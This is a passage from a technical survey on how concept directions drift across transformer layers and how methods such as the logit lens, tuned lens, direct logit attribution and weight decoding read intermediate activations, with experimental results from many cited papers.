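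Fernando and Guitchounts found almost no overlap between the outputs that one layer amplifies most and the inputs to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was at or near the chance level of 64/4,096, or 0.016. The measure covers only 64 directions at each end, and a concept can pass along a direction that neither layer amplifies strongly, so a low overlap doesn't rule out information passing between neighbouring layers.

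Fitted and causal maps can differ considerably even within a single layer. Oskin compared the matrix that best predicts a layer's output from its input with the layer's average Jacobian, and found a cosine similarity of 0.44. Stein's lemma implies that the two matrices are equal when the inputs are normally distributed. When Oskin replaced the real activations with normally distributed ones that had the same mean and covariance, the cosine similarity rose to 0.98. So the gap comes mainly from the non-normal shape of the real distribution, combined with the layer's nonlinearity.

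The 29-degree rotation is a fitted result that describes how a concept's direction at one layer relates to its direction at the next. It is a reasonable correction for a probe that has to read the concept at a different layer, but the Jacobian or an actual insertion is a safer guide to where an inserted vector will end up.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, followed such insertions to the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also shows that using the wrong basis can hide a real connection. To test whether one mid-network component (the writer) drives another (the reader), Oskin first described the writer through the unembedding and the reader in its own layer's basis. The predicted connections had a correlation of −0.02, as if the components were unrelated.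 When both were described in the reader's basis, the correlation was 0.28, and the connections outperformed a random control of the same size in 76% of cases.

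## Why representations move, and what happens when they are held in place

In Oskin's small models, concept directions rotate by about 29 degrees per layer. Residual connections remove most of the freedom for coordinates to differ between layers. If each layer could have its own coordinates, the rotation might be only a change of labels that doesn't affect what the model computes.

### Why layers can't choose their own coordinates

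Jeong and colleagues give the argument. Suppose someone rotates the stream by M(l) where it enters layer l and by a different M(l+1) where it enters the next layer, then tries to adjust the weights so that the model still computes the same function. The stream entering the next layer should be

M(l+1)·h(l) + M(l+1)·F(h(l))

but the residual connection delivers M(l)·h(l) in place of the first term. The layer has to supply the difference, (M(l+1) − M(l))·h(l), on top of its usual output. A linear layer can do this, because one can add the missing matrix to its weights. A nonlinear layer generally can't produce an exact linear copy of the stream. The difference vanishes when the two rotations are equal, so the only harmless change of basis is one that applies to the whole model.

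This argument is not a formal theorem, and a transformer's MLP might still be able to relabel the residual stream approximately. ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, satisfies ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so two hidden units can copy one coordinate exactly. A typical MLP has about four hidden units per dimension, so copying every coordinate would use about half of them. Normalization prevents the relabelling from being exact, because doubling the stream doubles the difference that the layer would have to supply but leaves the output of a normalized layer unchanged.

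To test the idea, Jeong and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and removed one ingredient at a time. For each layer, they found the input direction that the weight matrix responds to most strongly, then averaged the absolute cosine between the directions of neighbouring layers. Unrelated directions would average about 0.05.

| Network | Continuity of the weights | Accuracy |
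|---|---|---|
| Residual connection and ReLU | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Residual connection, no nonlinear function | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| ReLU, no residual connection | 0.36 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 0.04 | 70.6% |

The networks without residual connections also learned badly, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But one that used GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, reached 93.9% accuracy and still scored only 0.23.

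In the network without a nonlinear function, continuity between layers was high early in training and then fell. In a run that started from very small weights, it was 0.99 after one pass through the data and about 0.19 after 15. The Adam optimizer was moving the weights along directions that had no effect on the loss, so nothing reversed the movement. When Jeong and colleagues removed those movements from every update, continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period. They ran this experiment with only one random seed.

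They also rotated the layers of trained networks independently. In the linear network, compensating changes elsewhere kept accuracy at 91.5% however far the layers were rotated. The ReLU network's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 50.2% when the largest rotation angle was 57 degrees, and to chance at twice that angle.

Representational drift is therefore a real change in where the model encodes information, so undoing it with a fitted rotation corrects for a change in the model itself. Changing the basis consistently throughout the model still doesn't affect what it computes, which is why separately trained models can differ by an essentially random rotation, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found.

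However, a concept's direction can change between layers even when the layers share coordinates. In the ReLU network, the direction each layer responded to second most strongly had a continuity of only about 0.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers' strongest input directions have a mean cosine of 0.77 to 0.82 for the matrices that determine which tokens attention reads from, but 0.13 for the matrices that determine what it copies. These measurements also describe weights, so they don't establish how far the direction for a concept such as "dog" turns.

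### What makes directions turn

Oskin traces the turn to how each layer responds to its input. If A·h is the best linear approximation of what a layer adds to its input h, the map across the layer is I + A. Any matrix splits into a symmetric part, which stretches or shrinks space along fixed axes, and an antisymmetric part, which turns it. The layer in the earlier two-dimensional example was purely antisymmetric. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric part is 0.675 to 0.687 times the size of A, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix.

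By this measure the layers are almost as asymmetric as random matrices, so we should expect concepts to turn even if turning serves no special purpose. A layer reads through one set of weights and writes through another, and nothing in the architecture makes their product symmetric. The layer's nonlinearity also changes where the frame turns when it acts on activations that aren't normally distributed.

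Layers also write new content, which no rotation of the old activation can produce. Oskin looked for exceptions by fitting separate rotations for 44 kinds of token, using more than 700,000 positions in each of five models. A rotation explained only about 20% of the change for the best candidates, which were punctuation and function words such as "of", and 50% in the single best case.

Oskin's later paper, *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of what it received. Much of the content that seems new must therefore be old content that the layer has copied into different directions. A rotation can't capture this copying, because it moves content without duplicating it, but a general linear map can. This is a reason to try more than a Procrustes rotation before concluding that a late activation is largely unrelated to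 an early one.

### Why content stays away from the output directions

The unembedding computes each token's score along a particular direction. In Oskin's 12-layer models, attention's output stays 75 to 96 degrees from the direction of the final prediction at every layer. The MLPs' output is at about 85 degrees for most of the network and moves to about 55 degrees by the last layer. The final answer becomes the top choice and stays there from layer 9.2 on average, but only from the last layer for 39% of positions.

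Unrelated directions would also be about 90 degrees apart, but Oskin argues that the angle has a function here. Attention averages vectors, called values, from several positions in the text. If those values lay along the output directions, averaging would blend the predictions for one position into those for another. Keeping the values off those directions lets attention combine information without disturbing the prediction.

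To test this, Oskin rotated the values towards the output directions in five trained models and compared the damage with that from random rotations of the same size. Rotating towards the output raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as random rotations did at 10 degrees, and 84 times as much at 20 degrees. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large harms the model in any direction. When Oskin removed the averaging and let each position keep its own rotated value, the ratio dropped to 1.05 at 10 degrees and 1.14 at 20 degrees.

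The experiment is good evidence that small movements towards the output are unusually harmful, but weaker evidence for why. Most random directions in a 768-dimensional stream probably matter little to the model, so turning the values towards any direction that later layers read closely might also do far more harm than a random turn. The test without averaging helps, but removing averaging takes away most of what attention does, so that comparison presumably starts from a damaged model. The MLPs also avoid the output directions, even though they average nothing across positions, which is another difficulty for the explanation. Oskin answers that they write where the content they build on already lies.

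Even if the account is right, it explains only part of the drift. It explains why a middle layer is hard to read with the unembedding, but not why layers 4 and 5 encode the same concept differently, because the directions involved in that change are all far from the output.

Oskin measured these effects only in small models of one architecture, and only five of nine training runs succeeded. At least one of the findings, that the answer appears late, also holds in larger models. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded every layer of Gemma-2-2B with the model's unembedding on 1,000 text sequences. Early layers mostly gave the current token, middle layers gave nothing meaningful, and late layers gave the next token. The switch came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar transition. Lys, Gripon and colleagues did not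 test whether attention in those models needs protection from its own averaging.

Lys and colleagues regard the late switch as a defect. The residual connection keeps carrying the current token forward, while training asks for the next one. Their remedy is to shrink the old stream by a factor α before adding a layer's output:

h(l+1) = α·h(l) + F(h(l))

They tried this in models of about 150 million parameters, both at fixed layers and with a learned gate that chose where to apply it. The gate raised scores on four benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the score rose from 32.99 to 33.52. That gain is small compared with the 1.7-point spread in LAMBADA scores across Oskin's five successful runs, which differed only in their seed. The results also fit poorly with their explanation, because interference from the current token should matter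 most around and after the switch, but the best single layer to weaken was the first, and the learned gate settled on the last. Multiplying by α also weakens old content without rotating the direction that encodes it.

### Training layers to match the output

If middle layers are hard to read because they use different directions from the final layer, one could train them to use the same ones. Oskin tried two methods. Both decode each layer through the model's final normalization and unembedding, and add a penalty to the training loss when the result differs from the final prediction.

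The first penalty compares probability distributions, so it pushes each layer's prediction to match the final one in both answer and confidence. As Oskin raised its strength, the angle between the activation in the middle of the network and the final prediction fell from 75 degrees to 15. Each increase also worsened quality. Over the full range, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 0.271 to 0.142, and perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

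The second penalty looks only at the angle between the two sets of scores and ignores their size. Fifteen runs produced six usable models, which averaged 0.258 on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5, close to the ordinary models' 0.266 and 19.2. Their internals were very different:

| | Ordinary training | Angle penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs' total contribution to the answer's score | +255 | +9,103 |
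| Attention's total contribution | Almost none | −8,113 |
| Effective dimensions in use in the first half | About 25 | 14 |

The MLPs now write the answer at every layer, and attention cancels about nine tenths of what they write. This is almost invisible in perplexity and benchmark scores. A researcher who decoded the middle layers would find sensible predictions and could easily conclude that the network had simply become more transparent.

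In principle, this kind of training could impose a shared basis on the whole network. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the stream only 768 dimensions, so if two layers had exactly proportional scores, their normalized activations would have to point the same way. In practice, the angle levelled off near 13 degrees. The penalty also gives little weight to directions that barely affect the token scores, so concepts could keep rotating there.

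Oskin also tried to train models with the first six layers perpendicular to the final prediction and the last six aligned with it. When the loss alone encouraged this split, two of eight runs finished, one of them with poor results. Inserting a fixed random rotation between the two halves raised the success rate to seven of eight. A simpler rotation, which only swaps pairs of coordinates and flips signs, succeeded in all nine runs, compared with five of nine under ordinary training. But concept directions in the first half still turned by 28.7 degrees per layer, so the inserted rotation changed the starting frame without holding those directions in place. The rotation also changes the default map between the two halves, because a vector that crosses the boundary along the residual path arrives rotated.

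In a last variation, Oskin drew a basis at random and trained the first six layers to make their activations uncorrelated between coordinates in that basis. This worked in seven of eight runs and raised perplexity by 0.4. Oskin suggests that training several models into one chosen basis would make them easier to compare. That would be useful, but the method constrains only the covariance, which can stay fixed while individual concepts move from one axis to another.

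The results in *Through the Looking Glass* are not an independent check on any of this. Its five successful baselines have the same average perplexity (19.17) and the same range as those in the earlier paper, so they are almost certainly the same models. Its newly trained models change only the MLP's hidden units and have no alignment penalty.

Early-exit training applies a related pressure so that the model can stop early on easy tokens. LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al., 2024) trains middle layers to predict through the shared unembedding. Oskin notes that the LayerSkip paper compares perplexity and eleven benchmark scores with those of an unmodified model and reports a regression. Oskin's runs suggest also counting effective dimensions, since these quality measures can look normal while the internals change. How far this warning applies to LayerSkip is uncertain, because the training recipes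 differ and Oskin's models are very small.

A model can also stop early without changing its middle-layer representations. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes attaching a separate readout to a middle layer and passing its output through the model's own normalization and unembedding. The system accepts the early answer if its probability exceeds a threshold. Unlike LayerSkip, which trains the model until the identity map works, this approach fits a map to the existing model.

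### What deleting and swapping layers can show

Many layers still work when their inputs change drastically, although the evidence so far suggests that they need specific inputs. Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

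Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to Llama 2 and BERT. They skipped whole ranges of middle layers, reversed them, shuffled them, ran them in parallel from the same input and averaged the results, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer. Copying the centre layer did by far the most harm, followed by skipping layers, running them in parallel and reversing them. Shuffling them was among the least harmful changes. Performance fell most on mathematics and abstract reasoning. They conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it.

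A model's tolerance of a single layer deletion only weakly supports the first half of that conclusion. If concepts turn by 29 degrees per layer, a layer that receives its input one step early still picks up 87% of each concept. The residual connection also carries earlier content past any layer that misreads it. Lad and colleagues suspect that models act partly as an ensemble of many short paths, so that losing one has little effect. If a layer contributes little, deleting or moving it does little harm whatever basis it uses.

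The shuffling results are stronger evidence that layers can use activations from other depths. If they couldn't, running layers out of order should be no better than leaving them out, but it was clearly better. Similarly, *No Free Swap* (2026) swapped pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measured how much the output distribution changed, using KL divergence. The change was less than 0.10 for most pairs within layers 3 to 12, but more than 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer. Middle layers are evidently similar enough to process one another's inputs.

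The common ground between layers has limits. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that swapping two single layers barely affected an ordinary model, but swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle reduced it to random performance. Models that had grown deeper during training were less affected. Gradual drift would produce this failure over longer distances, but it could also occur if later blocks needed results that earlier ones had not yet computed.

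Which layers matter also depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that shallow ones mattered most for likelihood and retrieval, while middle and deep ones were essential for reasoning and generation. A model with layers removed may therefore still predict most next tokens correctly but be unable to solve a multi-step problem.

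These experiments average over everything a layer reads and don't track any single concept. A few stable directions could therefore keep the model working even if the direction for sarcasm, for example, rotated so far that later layers could no longer read it. A more informative deletion test would remove the same several layers in two runs, replacing them with the identity in one and a fitted rotation in the other. Any improvement with the rotation would measure how much of the damage came from drift.

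### When learned mixing replaces the identity path

The pinning argument depends on the residual connection passing the stream on unchanged. Hyper-connections, the multi-stream design described earlier, alter that path. With X holding one stream per row, Zhao and colleagues give an update of the form

X(l+1) = H·X(l) + w·F(r·X(l))

where r combines the streams into the one vector that the layer reads, w distributes the layer's output among them, and H is a learned matrix that mixes the streams.

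H mixes whole streams without mixing their coordinates. For example, coordinate 12 of a stream can receive content from coordinate 12 of the others, but never from coordinate 13. So the argument still holds for feature directions, because if the coordinates rotated differently at each layer, the layer would still have to supply a difference it can't produce.

The numbering of the streams isn't fixed in this way. Renumbering them at layer 20 and rearranging H, r and w to match gives exactly the same model, and the renumbering can differ at every layer. If the mixing weights are constants with no constraint on their values, any invertible recombination of the streams works too. "Stream 0" at one depth therefore need not be the same stream as "stream 0" at another. The product of the mixing matrices between the two depths determines how their streams are related.

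In practice the mixing is often slight. The original hyper-connections learned H freely. A later version, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), made H doubly stochastic for stability, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined three designs with this constraint in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters. The largest entry in each row was typically close to 1 and on the diagonal, so the learned H was near the identity in all three. *Chimera* (2026), an image-generation design, fixes H to the identity and keeps only the learned reading and writing.

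The constraint may be part of the reason mixing stays close to the identity. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that unconstrained mixing improves models and that the usual way of imposing the constraint reduces the gain. *cmHC* (2026) treats too little mixing as a problem to fix. But a constrained model can still rely heavily on mixing, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, described earlier, does in its first half.

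Because the constraint makes each column of H add up to 1, mixing never changes the sum of the streams, and only the layers' writes do. That sum behaves like an ordinary residual stream with its identity path intact, so it is a natural place to start when adapting single-stream interpretability methods. However, the sum doesn't determine what each layer reads, because each layer takes its own weighted combination of the streams. A vector changes the sum by the same amount whichever stream it is added to, but the choice of stream can greatly change how strongly it reaches later layers.

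## Decoding a middle layer with the output matrix: the logit lens and learned translators

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a middle layer's activation, as if it were the final one. The method needs no training and often gives sensible words. But in Oskin's small models, middle layers write almost at right angles to the output directions, so a lens that reads only those directions will miss most of what these layers write. The logit lens in effect uses the identity as its map from the middle of the network to the end, and learned translators replace it with a fitted map. They recover more, but make it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the layer or from the translator.

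### How the logit lens works

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. It has four steps:

1. Run a text through the model and record the activation h(l) at one layer and position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to it.
3. Multiply by the unembedding U to get the token scores.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as the model does at its output, and look at the top tokens.

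The model's real scores also include everything that the later layers add:

model: U · Norm(h(l) + all later updates)

logit lens: U · Norm(h(l))

The logit lens sets the updates from every layer after the one being decoded to zero, so it gives exactly what the model would output if those layers were deleted.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, middle layers gave plausible guesses, and late layers refined them. For example, an early guess completed "aut" in "We train GPT-3, an aut" as "autoreceptor", and later layers gave "autoregressive". Sometimes the answer appeared only in the last few layers, as with the second "plasma" in a text that contains "when people say plasma" twice. The model must have stored the word before then, either in a form that the unembedding can't read or at the earlier position, from which a late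 attention head could copy it.

According to nostalgebraist, the logit lens works because of weight decay as well as residual connections. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. In the same post, nostalgebraist also pointed out that the lens would fail on a model that did the same computation but rotated the vector at every layer. Jeong and colleagues' argument rules out such free rotations in a residual network, but feature directions can still turn for other reasons.

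### Where it fails

Other models are much harder to read this way. Belrose and colleagues decoded GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample text and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. nostalgebraist had tried passing the activation through the model's last layer before decoding it, but this only partly solved the problem in the GPT-Neo family. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token.

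The logit lens can easily rank the input token first in models that use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, as GPT-2 does. In these models, a token's embedding decodes to that same token until the layers have added enough to the residual stream to outweigh it. A top-ranked input token therefore doesn't show that the model predicts a repetition.

The lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large sample and comparing them with the model's average output probabilities. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which means that for a typical token the model predicts, the lens's average probability was 16 to 32 times too low. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

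Bias this large makes it misleading to describe the sequence of decoded outputs as a model updating its beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because an observer could then profit by betting against them. With the logit lens, an observer could reliably profit by betting on the tokens whose probabilities it underestimates.

Newer models have these problems too. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with a trained lens on Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo2-32B. The logit lens almost never found the model's final prediction until the last phase of the network, which averaged about a fifth of the layers across the eight models they studied. The trained lens ranked that token first about 20% of the time from layer 1 onwards.

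### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues derived the tuned lens by making two changes to the logit lens. The first addresses the later updates, which are not zero on average. Suppose the last ten layers always add a vector that lowers the scores of rare tokens. The unembedding depends on that vector, and the logit lens leaves it out for every input. A learned offset b(l) can stand in for it:

U · Norm(h(l) + b(l))

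The second change addresses drift, which a constant offset can't correct. A learned matrix A(l) first converts the activation into the directions that the unembedding expects:

tuned lens: U · Norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l))

The pair A(l) and b(l) is the layer's translator. If A(l) is the identity and b(l) is zero, this is the logit lens again.

Training adjusts each layer's translator to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, while the model's weights stay frozen. Every translator starts as the identity. Training runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, using 2^18 tokens per step, or about 66 million in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, with gradients clipped to length 1 and a weight decay of 0.001. Where possible, the text comes from the validation set of the model's own training data.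 Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

One could instead train a new unembedding for each layer, but in Pythia 12B that matrix would be about ten times larger than a translator. Belrose and colleagues found that this approach took considerably more training and often gave worse perplexity.

On 16.4 million held-out tokens per model, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and its bias was much smaller. It also varied less between separately trained models.

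The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues defined a question's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, questions that took longer to learn also took more layers on all 11 tasks they report, but with the logit lens the correlation was negative on two of them (−0.34 on one, where the tuned lens gave +0.59).

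### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A fitted map can rely on directions that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the activation's component along it to its average value, because zero might be far outside the normal range. They then removed the same directions from the model's own activations and measured the change in its final output.

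At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model.

A second test compared the kind of change as well as its size. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced an activation's content along the lens's ten most influential directions with content from another text, then compared the resulting change in the lens's probabilities with the change in the model's. The two changes agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Both tests used small models, but they are good evidence that the translator uses directions the model also uses.

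### Using a translator where it wasn't trained

Applying layer 10's translator at layer 14 again assumes a shared basis, with an identity map between the two layers. Belrose and colleagues measured how much such transfers increased prediction loss in Pythia 12B, compared with using the translator at its own layer. The increase was usually small for nearby layers and rose with the drift in covariance.

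The drop in performance also depends on the direction of transfer. Translators did worse when moved from layers with this model's two outlier coordinates to layers without them than when moved in the opposite direction. Covariance similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

Translators transfer better between versions of a model than between distant layers. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna, and on a set of chat conversations the difference was not significant. This kind of fine-tuning seems to change the model's directions much less than moving many layers deeper does.

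*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) measures how compatible a layer is with the final one by the divergence that remains after training. This is reasonable for comparing similar models at the same depth. However, the divergence doesn't measure drift alone, because it will also be high if the layer's directions haven't drifted but the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

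### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din and colleagues decode a layer by mapping its activation to the final layer with the regression maps described earlier, then applying the output step. At every layer up to 44 in the 48-layer GPT-2, this raised the rate at which the top token matched the model's final choice by more than 20 percentage points over the identity map. For BERT, they also checked by hand whether the top five tokens fitted the sentence. About 85% did with regression, compared with 53% with the identity map.

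Regression minimizes squared error, which weights every direction by how much it varies, including directions that barely affect the output, so a few outlier coordinates can account for much of the fit. The tuned lens is the more natural choice for decoding because it is trained with KL divergence, which depends only on the output probabilities. But regression can map between any two layers, and it needs far less data and no gradient descent. A tuned-lens translator maps only to the output, and the vector it produces need not resemble the real final activation in directions that barely affect the predictions.

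These maps are also useful for early exit. With a 24-layer GPT-2 and a target of 95% agreement with the full model, regression saved 3.3 layers on average and the identity map saved 1.4. A fitted map is easy to defend here because it doesn't matter whether the model or the map did the last part of the computation.

### Can a translator give the answer too early?

The *Tuned Lens* documentation describes the decoded output as "the best prediction that can be made" from a layer's activations. This matters for interpretability because the model itself may not have made that prediction yet.

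Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". By layer 8 the last position encodes "capital" and "France", but the model doesn't retrieve the answer until layer 15. During training, layer 8's translator can learn to raise the scores of "Paris" and "French" in response to "France", and the scores of "Paris", "London" and "Rome" in response to "capital". "Paris" gets both increases, so it ranks first. A researcher would conclude that layer 8 already encoded the answer, even though the translator supplied it.

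Translators are trained to match the model's own outputs rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward them for learning facts that the model lacks. But "Paris" is in the model's outputs, so this choice of target doesn't show at which layer the model computed it. The causal tests don't show this either, because removing "France" at layer 8 would harm both the lens's prediction and the model's, even if the lens used "France" to predict "Paris" well before the model did.

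A better defence is that an affine map can only add up contributions from features. It can't, for example, raise a score when exactly one of two features is present and lower it when both are. If a lens gives the right answer on a task that requires this, the model's layers, rather than the lens, have probably combined the features. Such tasks are a better test of when the model computes an answer than simple facts are.

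There is also evidence that translators do not just repeat the final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the final one. A translator that copied the final answer would have been at chance throughout. However, the tuned lens could still have added associations it learned from ordinary text, and these would favour the correct answer.

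Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three models that accept images whether a given object was in a picture. They recorded the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. Simple classifiers could recover much about the picture from these scores alone, including details that weren't in the question, such as the object's material. The final "yes" and "no" scores mainly held information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. So translators preserve information beyond the answer, although a classifier can use numerical differences too small to change the top token.

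The objection is strongest at the first few layers. After one layer, an activation holds little more than the current token and some context. An affine map from there to the output can act as a table of which token usually follows which. The 20% that Lombardo and colleagues found at layer 1 may come largely from such a table, though they interpret it as predictive information that the model already holds in overlapping directions. A simple control is to train a translator on the embeddings, which shows how much it can predict before any layer has run.

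The same caution applies outside language. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) trained translators that turn the middle layers of three weather models into maps of wind and pressure. All three models fixed large-scale patterns first and finer ones later. Beylich and colleagues also skipped all the processing blocks and concluded that the encoder and decoder do a significant part of the forecasting. That conclusion is safest when drawn without a translator, because a translator could do some of the forecasting itself.

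### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes everything in the stream at one layer. Direct logit attribution decodes what a single component, such as an attention head, wrote. The last activation is the sum of the embedding and all the components' writes, so a token's score is a sum too:

score(t) = Σ (w(c) · u(t)) / ρ

Here w(c) is what component c wrote and u(t) is the token's unembedding direction, with the fixed parts of the final normalization merged in. That normalization divides by the scale ρ. The sum is exact if ρ keeps its value from the actual run. Removing a component also changes ρ, which is one reason attribution can misestimate the effect of a removal, as it did in GPT-2 Small with an error of 49%.

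The identity is the right map for each component's direct path to the output, so the sum requires no assumption about drift. But a term in the sum doesn't measure the component's overall effect, because later layers may remove what the component wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented such a case in a four-layer model. They tracked one head in the first layer by measuring how much of its output was still in the stream:

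(stream · output) / ‖output‖²

This ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention block, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues kept that output out of the six heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to the first head's output rather than opposing it by coincidence.

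Attribution gives the first head and the six erasing heads large contributions with opposite signs (a correlation of −0.70). To show how this can mislead, Janiak and colleagues used the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution indicated that the first head raised "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed, and the same happened on three other prompts. The head was adding much the same vector whatever the text, so it wasn't using the prompt to choose the word. Four other heads lost most of their contribution under the same test, as expected if they used the prompt.

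This was one head in a very small model, but large opposing contributions are common. Oskin found that across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Thousands of components therefore look important when contributions are counted by absolute size, but only dozens do when they are measured against the net. In Oskin's main model, keeping eight components at a position and setting the others there to zero still produced the same token, while keeping eight random components never did in 115 tests.

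Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching. Patching also captures a component's indirect effects, which attribution leaves out.

### Decoding the weights themselves

One can also multiply a weight vector by the unembedding, without running the model on any text. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to all the attention and MLP weights, mostly in GPT-2 Medium. If E is the matrix that turns an activation into token scores, and E′ is a matrix that turns the scores back into the activation, then an MLP unit's output vector v becomes vE, a list of the tokens it promotes. A matrix W that reads the stream and writes to it becomes E′WE, a table of which input tokens promote which output tokens. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the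 model to classify film reviews, the changes in its weights decoded to words that express opinions about films.

In practice, Dar and colleagues use the transpose of E in place of E′, because the exact inverse spreads a vector's content over the whole vocabulary and the top few tokens don't represent it well. They also ignore LayerNorm, reasoning that it changes only a vector's length. This is true of the division but not of the learned weights, which stretch some coordinates more than others.

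The method relies on the identity map more than the logit lens does. It describes the direct path to the output for weights that write to the stream, but for weights that read from the stream, it assumes that a middle layer encodes each token along the same direction as the output does. Oskin avoids this assumption by building a separate table for each layer, averaging the input to the layer's MLP for each token across many contexts. Decoding the weights with these tables recovered 58.9% of the eight tokens that drive an MLP unit most strongly, 37 times the chance rate. A tuned lens is another possible correction. Belrose and colleagues found that it never made decoded weights less interpretable and made them more interpretable in some models.

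### Do multilingual models think in English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on prompts whose answer is a single word in another language, such as Chinese. At each layer it compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English equivalent, leaving out words that begin with the same token in both languages. English words had high probabilities in the middle layers, which suggested that the model passes through English before reaching its answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found the same pattern in other models. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the Dutch word "groenten", "vegetables" appeared in the middle layers. The pattern was strongest in Gemma-2-27b and weaker in Aya-23-35B, which is more multilingual.

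The result depends partly on the lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations from the second half of the network. On open-ended questions that didn't involve English, English made up a large share of the logit lens's output, while the tuned lens mostly gave the language of the question. The third method doesn't use the output directions. It fits one cluster per language at each layer and finds the cluster closest to each activation. This also favoured the question's language, particularly in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

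None of the three gives the true answer by itself. The logit lens may favour English because of its bias. The tuned lens may favour the question's language because it is trained to match the final output, which is in that language. A cluster may reflect only that Turkish texts produce similar activations, regardless of what the model does with them next.

The text used to fit a lens also affects what it decodes. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted lenses to different languages and used them to decode the same activations. Regression lenses fitted to English and to Chinese gave different top tokens on 94% of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B. English and Chinese versions of the Jacobian lens, which uses an averaged causal map, disagreed on every prompt at one layer of Ministral-3-8B. At that layer, lenses refitted on more text in the same language disagreed on at most 10%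 of prompts.

He and colleagues also split the unembedding into features that related tokens share. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and German Jacobian lenses drew mainly on the same feature for 81% of prompts. The activation apparently determined the concept, and the text used to fit the lens often determined the language of the word for it. Yom Din and colleagues had earlier found that their regressions lost only a little accuracy when moved between Wikipedia and news articles, but both collections were in English, so that result doesn't rule out an effect of language.

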